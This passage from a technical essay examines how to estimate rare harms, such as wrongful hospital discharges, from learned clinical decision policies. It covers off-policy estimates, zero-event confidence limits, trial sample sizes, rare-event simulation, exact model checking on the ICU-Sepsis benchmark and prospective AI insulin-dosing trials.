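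So FQE can work, at least for estimating average returns from ten million recorded steps when a simulated clinician bases decisions only on information the analyst can see. Hospital records have neither that much data nor that assurance about how decisions were made. The tests are also weak evidence about the tail, because the analysis took the average score from each training run and then averaged the middle half of the runs. A policy that occasionally did terrible harm could still have looked well calibrated.

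Few clinical studies make even this kind of check. Of 50 studies published between 2016 and 2026 that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 relied only on past records, two used a simulator and three tested their policy in a prospective human trial. Forty-three used data grouped into regular periods. For most published policies, therefore, nobody knows how far off the estimates are. They are not necessarily wrong by the same factor as in the insulin simulator, which is much simpler than a hospital.

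### What bounds, sensitivity analysis and abstaining can rescue

Researchers who develop these methods accept much of this and reply that good practice is to report the uncertainty. Honest bounds do prevent overconfident claims. In the 80% example, one wrongful discharge among the 115 matching records gives an estimated rate of 0.87%, with an upper 95% limit of 4.1% by a standard calculation for small counts. At that upper limit, the learned policy's CVaR at 5% would be −7.6 instead of the true −1.14, so the records could not support a claim that the policy was as safe as an expert with a rate of 0.2%.

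Bounds are more useful for exposing a dangerous policy. Ten wrongful discharges among the 115 would give an estimate of 8.7% and a lower limit of 4.7%, enough to reject the policy without trying it on anyone. But bounds account only for chance variation and are valid only if the weights are right, so in the example with frail patients they would converge on 0.2%.

Sensitivity analysis addresses that problem by calculating how wrong the weights would have to be to change the conclusion. If hidden factors could make the true weights of the wrongly discharged patients up to twice the estimated weights, their rate under the learned policy could be as high as 0.4% instead of 0.2%. Reaching the true rate of 1% would take a factor of five. The data can't show whether a factor of five is plausible, but a doctor who knows how often frailty keeps patients in hospital may be able to judge. The analysis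 becomes much harder over many decisions, because a small allowance for error at each step compounds into a very wide range of possible results.

A sensitivity analysis also covers only the error it was designed for. Rhee calculated an E-value, which measures how strongly an unmeasured factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. The largest three-month gain had an E-value of 18.37, which would normally suggest a very robust result, yet the gain nearly vanished when the reward changed. The E-value is also doubtful because Rhee derived it by dividing the gain by its standard error, so a larger study would produce a higher E-value for the same gain, even if hidden factors were just as strong.

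The most effective remedy is to leave the decision to clinicians wherever the records have too little overlap. Suppose the policy intervenes in only one of the 20 decisions and clinicians make the other 19 as before. Those 19 no longer affect the weight, so about 8,000 of the 10,000 records match instead of 115. At a rate of 1%, those 8,000 include about 80 wrongful discharges. The diuretic policy of Lee and colleagues is close to this design because it seldom departs from usual practice.

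The rule for abstaining has to apply to each kind of patient separately. Rhee's checklist sets a minimum effective sample size of 10% of the records for importance weighting. The earlier example with a healthier and a sicker half passes this test at about 18%, although it has almost no matching records for the sicker half. Abstaining also can't fix confounding, because patients who look well covered in the database may include frail ones whom doctors rarely sent home.

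Abstaining also limits what the policy can achieve. If clinicians have never discharged a certain kind of patient on day 1, a policy that abstains will keep those patients until day 3, as clinicians do, and lose the saved days that made the learned policy attractive. To find out whether such patients could safely leave earlier, a hospital would have to discharge some of them earlier, under supervision, and follow their outcomes.

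## How many patients it takes to see a rare wrongful discharge

A hospital that follows the learned policy under supervision for 200 patients may find no wrongful discharges even if the true error rate is 1%, as in the running example. The chance of this is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%.

### What a test with no errors shows

The same calculation in reverse gives an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate is w and patients' outcomes are independent, n patients include no errors with probability (1 − w)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

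(1 − w)ⁿ = 0.05, so w = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/n.

| Patients tested | Upper limit if there are no errors | Chance of no errors at a true rate of 1% | Chance of no errors at a true rate of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 37% | 82% |
| 200 | 1.49% | 13% | 67% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.7% | 37% |
| 1,500 | 0.20% | under 0.001% | 5% |

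Showing that a policy's error rate is below the expert's 0.2% therefore takes about 1,500 patients without an error. If the 781 in the Auto-ALS results is the number of episodes, even no errors in all of them would only show that the rate is below 0.38%.

The last column shows a drawback of requiring zero errors. A policy exactly as safe as the expert would pass the 1,500-patient test only 5% of the time, and one with a quarter of the expert's error rate would still fail more than half the time. A better plan allows for some errors. With one error, the upper limit falls to 0.2% at about 2,400 patients, and with two, at about 3,150.

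Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the zero-event limit and suggest accepting less than 95% confidence in early studies. Their example is a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take an added protective treatment and none loses hearing, the result rules out a 31% rate at 90% confidence but not at 95%. The lower confidence level is reasonable for choosing which treatments to study further, but it would be a poor basis for letting a policy discharge patients.

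The calculation also assumes that the hospital finds every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study with no harmful events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed and for how long. If follow-up finds only half of wrongful discharges, the upper limit for 1,500 patients with none detected is about 0.4%, not 0.2%.

In a simulator, the more likely problem is that episodes are not independent. Running 50 simulated patients 40 times each gives 2,000 episodes but still only 50 patients. If the policy always fails the same 1% of patients, there is a 61% chance that the 50 include none of them, however many times each is run.

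### Comparing two policies

To compare error rates, researchers usually choose a sample size with 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of patients needed per policy is roughly

n = 7.85 × [w₁(1 − w₁) + w₂(1 − w₂)] / (w₁ − w₂)²

For rates of 1% and 0.2%, the formula gives about 1,460 patients per policy. The test would then compare about 15 errors under the learned policy with about three under the expert. The formula is rough for such small counts, and a standard correction raises the number of patients to about 1,700 per policy.

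Comparing average returns takes far more patients. The same formula applies, with the variances of the returns in the brackets and the difference in averages in the denominator. At P = 10, the variances are 1.08 for the learned policy and 0.18 for the expert, and the averages differ by 0.007, which would take about 200,000 patients per policy to detect. That difference is arguably too small to matter, but the policies' error rates differ fivefold, and a study of 1,500 patients per policy would probably detect the difference in error rates but not the difference in averages. At P = 20, where the expert clearly has the better average, detecting the difference in averages still takes about 7,200 patients per policy.

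Showing that two policies are equally safe is harder than showing that they differ. If both had an error rate of 0.2%, a non-inferiority trial with a margin of 0.1 percentage points would need about 31,000 patients per policy.

*Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* objects to the common habit of calling a sample too small when one treatment has no events and the other has a moderate number, since that is clear evidence of a difference. If the groups are the same size and have the same true error rate, the chance that six errors all fall in the same group is 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%, so six against none is significant at the usual 5% level, but five against none is not. When neither group has an error, the data contain almost no information about which policy is safer.

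### Why the sample's own tail doesn't help

CVaR calculated from the sample can't reflect a harm the sample doesn't contain. In the clean test of 200 patients, every return is 0.95, so the average of the worst 1% is also 0.95, but its true value is −9.5. The bootstrap interval has zero width, as in the earlier example of a sample with no −49.

This problem remains even if one of the 200 patients is wrongly discharged. About 37% of bootstrap resamples leave that patient out, so the upper end of the interval for CVaR at 1% is still 0.95, the value for a policy that never makes an error.

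The zero-event limit does better because it allows for errors that haven't happened yet. After 200 discharges with no errors, the wrongful discharge rate could still be as high as 1.49%, and CVaR at 5% could then be as low as −2.2. This calculation must take the return after a wrongful discharge from the reward function, because no patient in the sample was wrongfully discharged.

### Ways to need fewer episodes

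If researchers know which patients are at risk, they can test more of them and weight the results by how common those patients are. With groups k that make up shares W_k of all patients, the estimated error rate is

w = Σ W_k × (errors in group k) / (patients tested in group k)

Suppose hard cases are a known 2% of patients, and the policy wrongly discharges half of them and no one else. The overall wrongful discharge rate is then 1%. Testing the policy on 1,000 ordinary patients estimates this rate with a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. Testing it on 1,000 hard cases gives a standard error of 0.02 × √(0.25/1,000), or 0.03 points, about a tenth as large. Ordinary sampling would need about 100,000 patients to match that precision.

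This saving depends on both assumptions. If hard cases are actually 3% of patients, the true rate is 1.5%, and testing more hard cases won't reveal the mistake. If the policy also wrongly discharges 0.2% of everyone else, the estimate misses those errors, and ruling them out takes about 1,500 more ordinary patients. Oversampling saves effort on dangers researchers already know about. The psychiatric cases that Schmidgall and colleagues designed to provoke errors can't be reweighted, because nobody knows what share of real patients they represent.

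Multilevel splitting works in a simulator that can save an episode and restart it from the same point. Physicists developed the idea around 1950 to estimate how many particles pass through a thick shield. The researcher divides the path to the rare event into stages, such as slightly low oxygen, very low oxygen, and discharge in that condition. At each stage, the researcher copies the episodes that reach it and continues them with new random numbers. The probability of the event is the product of the probabilities of passing from each stage to the next.

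For an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, four stages with a probability of 10% each are enough. With 1,000 runs per stage, the standard error is roughly 19% of the true value. Without splitting, the same 4,000 runs would probably contain no events, and matching that precision would take about 280,000 runs. Splitting works well when patients deteriorate gradually and the researcher can measure how close they are to harm. It helps little when the policy sends home a patient who looks well, because there are no intermediate stages at which to copy runs.

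In adversarial search, a program varies the simulated patient's condition, or the chance events during the episode, to make a wrongful discharge as likely as possible. This can quickly find an error that random testing would take years to reach, and doctors can then judge whether such a patient could exist. But it doesn't give an error rate. If a search finds 40 wrongful discharges in 1,000 attempts, the 4% depends on how the search chose its cases, and all 40 may be small variations on one unusual patient. A search that finds no errors doesn't set an upper limit on the rate either. Adversarial search is probably most useful for identifying groups of hard cases, so that researchers can then estimate what share of real patients belong to them.

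Extreme-value methods estimate the probability of an outcome worse than any in the data. They rest on a theorem that, under fairly general conditions, the part of a distribution beyond a high threshold u has approximately this shape:

Pr(L > u + y | L > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here L is a loss, σ sets the scale, and ξ determines how heavy the tail is. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

Suppose that among 10,000 patients, oxygen saturation falls more than 10 points after discharge in 100, and that σ is 2. The estimated share whose saturation falls more than 20 points is 0.007% if ξ is 0 and 0.03% if ξ is 0.2. With only 100 patients beyond the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so it would be hard to distinguish these two values from the data, even though the risk is nearly five times as high when ξ is 0.2.

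The method also assumes that the worst cases follow the same pattern as the moderately bad ones. A policy that misreads a missing blood test as a normal result could cause severe harm without also producing milder cases. In the running example, a sample without errors contains only returns of 0.95, and no formula can extrapolate from those to −9.5.

### Exact calculation in a finite model

If a simulator has a limited number of states and known probabilities of moving between them, there is no need to sample episodes. Under a fixed policy π, let x(s) be the probability that a patient in state s is eventually wrongly discharged. It equals 1 in the wrongful-discharge state and 0 in the other final states. Everywhere else,

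x(s) = Σ Pr(s′ | s, π(s)) × x(s′)

with the sum running over the possible next states. Suppose that each day a patient has a 0.1% chance of a wrongful discharge, a 49.9% chance of a safe one and a 50% chance of staying in the same state. Then x = 0.001 + 0.5x, and x is exactly 0.2%. An event with a probability of one in a billion would be just as easy to calculate.

Probabilistic model checking solves such equations for large models and for more complicated questions about the course of an episode. *ICU-Sepsis*, by Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, provides a model small enough for this. The model has 716 states and the AI Clinician's 25 dose combinations, and is built from the records of about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients. The reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, with no discounting, so the average return is the probability of survival.

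| Policy or source | Survival | Average steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.78 | 9.45 |
| Estimated clinicians' policy | 0.78 | 9.22 |
| Optimal policy in the model | 0.88 | 10.99 |
| Patient records | 0.77 | 13.27 |

Random treatment does as well as the clinicians because Choudhary and colleagues kept an action in a given state only if clinicians had used it there more than 20 times, and gave every other action the average effect of the ones they kept. This avoids the false cures that Liventsev and colleagues found in GYMIC, but it also keeps a reckless treatment from doing much harm, so the model is badly suited to testing for rare disasters.

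Simulated episodes under the clinicians' policy are also about 30% shorter than those in the records. The model closely follows the AI Clinician's procedure, so it may have the same fault, which Ji and colleagues traced to cutting off long stays.

Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, applied model checking to this benchmark using COOL-MC, a program that follows a trained policy through every state it can reach and passes the resulting model to a model checker. Gross found that the probability of survival lies between 0.633 and 0.8751 under every possible policy. A trained neural network reached 0.8751, as expected, because it first learned to imitate the optimal policy, and during further training a safeguard replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one.

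Questions about how the policy treats patients are more useful. Under the trained policy, 21.6% of patients survive without ever receiving fluids or vasopressors, and 10.3% at some point receive the highest dose of both. A hospital could use the same method to calculate how often a policy discharges patients still on vasopressors, the problem Ji and colleagues found by inspecting simulated courses. But ICU-Sepsis has no discharge action, so Gross couldn't calculate a rate of wrongful discharge.

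Gross also tested which measurements the policy used and found that the fluid dose over the previous four hours was the most important input in 93.4% of states. Gross warns that the policy may be adjusting the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. The previous dose may instead be a convenient way to identify the state, because each state has one fixed set of measurements and the network only has to tell 716 sets apart. Either way, such a policy could fail on real patients, and its survival figure doesn't reflect that risk.

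Gross presents exact probabilities as an advance on off-policy estimates, which vary by chance. But the model's own probabilities come from the same kind of records, and the calculation treats them as certain. If clinicians used a treatment 21 times in some state and no patient died at the next step, the model's risk of death at that step is zero. The true risk could be as high as 13% by the zero-event formula.

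The same limit applies to all evidence from simulators. A million simulated episodes would measure a 1% error rate to within 0.02 percentage points, but if the simulator had half as many frail patients as the hospital, the real rate could still be 2%. In ICU-Sepsis, survival under the clinicians' policy is within about one percentage point of survival in the records. That is good agreement for a model of sepsis, but a gap of one percentage point is as large as the learned policy's entire error rate in the running example. Choudhary and colleagues say the benchmark should not guide medical practice, and Gross repeats the warning.

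### What prospective studies report

Insulin dosing is a useful parallel to discharge because too high a dose can cause severe hypoglycaemia, a dangerous fall in blood sugar. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested a learned dosing policy in stages. It compared the policy's doses with those of 15 physicians on past cases, then checked the policy on patients from another hospital. Bedside doctors then reviewed 40 of the policy's treatment plans and used the ones they accepted. Finally, 16 patients received doses based on its recommendations for up to five days.

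The early stages provided little evidence about severe harm. On the past cases, the policy's doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.18 units on average over 226 doses. A single overdose of 39 units would have added only 0.17 to that average. In the final trial, average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, but with 16 patients, the upper limit on its rate is 17%.

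*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, reports a randomized trial in three Chinese hospitals that assigned 75 patients to an AI dosing system and 74 to senior physicians for five days. Blood sugar was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the physicians, which met the trial's criterion for non-inferiority. Neither group had any severe hypoglycaemia. The upper limit on its rate is about 4% in each group, so the trial couldn't show whether it was more or less common with the system than with the physicians. Ying and colleagues chose the sample size to compare time in the target range, not to detect such a difference.

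Pooling several trials would lower these limits, but *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a systematic review, found that studies differed greatly in their systems, patients, durations and safety measures. Seeing no harm from one dosing system is therefore weak evidence that another is safe.

Doctors could also reject the recommendations in both trials. They accepted 90.2% in the trial by Wang and colleagues and 98.9% in the later one. The results therefore reflect the system and the doctors together, and a hospital that removed the doctors would need new evidence. If a discharge policy wrongly recommended discharge for 1% of patients and doctors stopped nine in ten of those discharges, only one patient per thousand would be wrongly discharged. Independent reviewers who also judged the rejected recommendations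 would have about ten times as many errors to count.

A prospective test also needs a rule for when to stop. Ying and colleagues' article doesn't describe one for severe harm. Trials of ordinary treatments vary widely:

| Trial | Monitoring for harm |
|---|---|
| *STAT trial*, two operations for a bowel disease of newborns | Review after 40 patients, with a rule to stop for significantly more deaths or serious complications in one group (p < 0.01) |
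| *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, fluids or vasopressors for sepsis | Committee review after 500 patients, with a stopping rule for benefit but none for harm |
| *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial | Safety analysis every six months |
| *WIse CHoices in the ICU (WICH‐ICU)*, fewer routine tests in Swedish intensive care | Monthly reports on deaths in each unit, with a preset trigger for review |

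A formal rule isn't necessarily sensitive. If the 40 newborns were split into two groups of 20 and one group had no deaths, the other would need seven to reach p < 0.01 on an exact test. The Swedish design is probably the best model for a discharge policy, because the reviewers see results every month and can recommend suspending the change in a single unit.

In the running example, a hospital might decide to stop if three of the first 300 patients were wrongly discharged. A policy as safe as the expert would trigger this rule 2.3% of the time, while a policy with a 1% error rate would trigger it 58% of the time.
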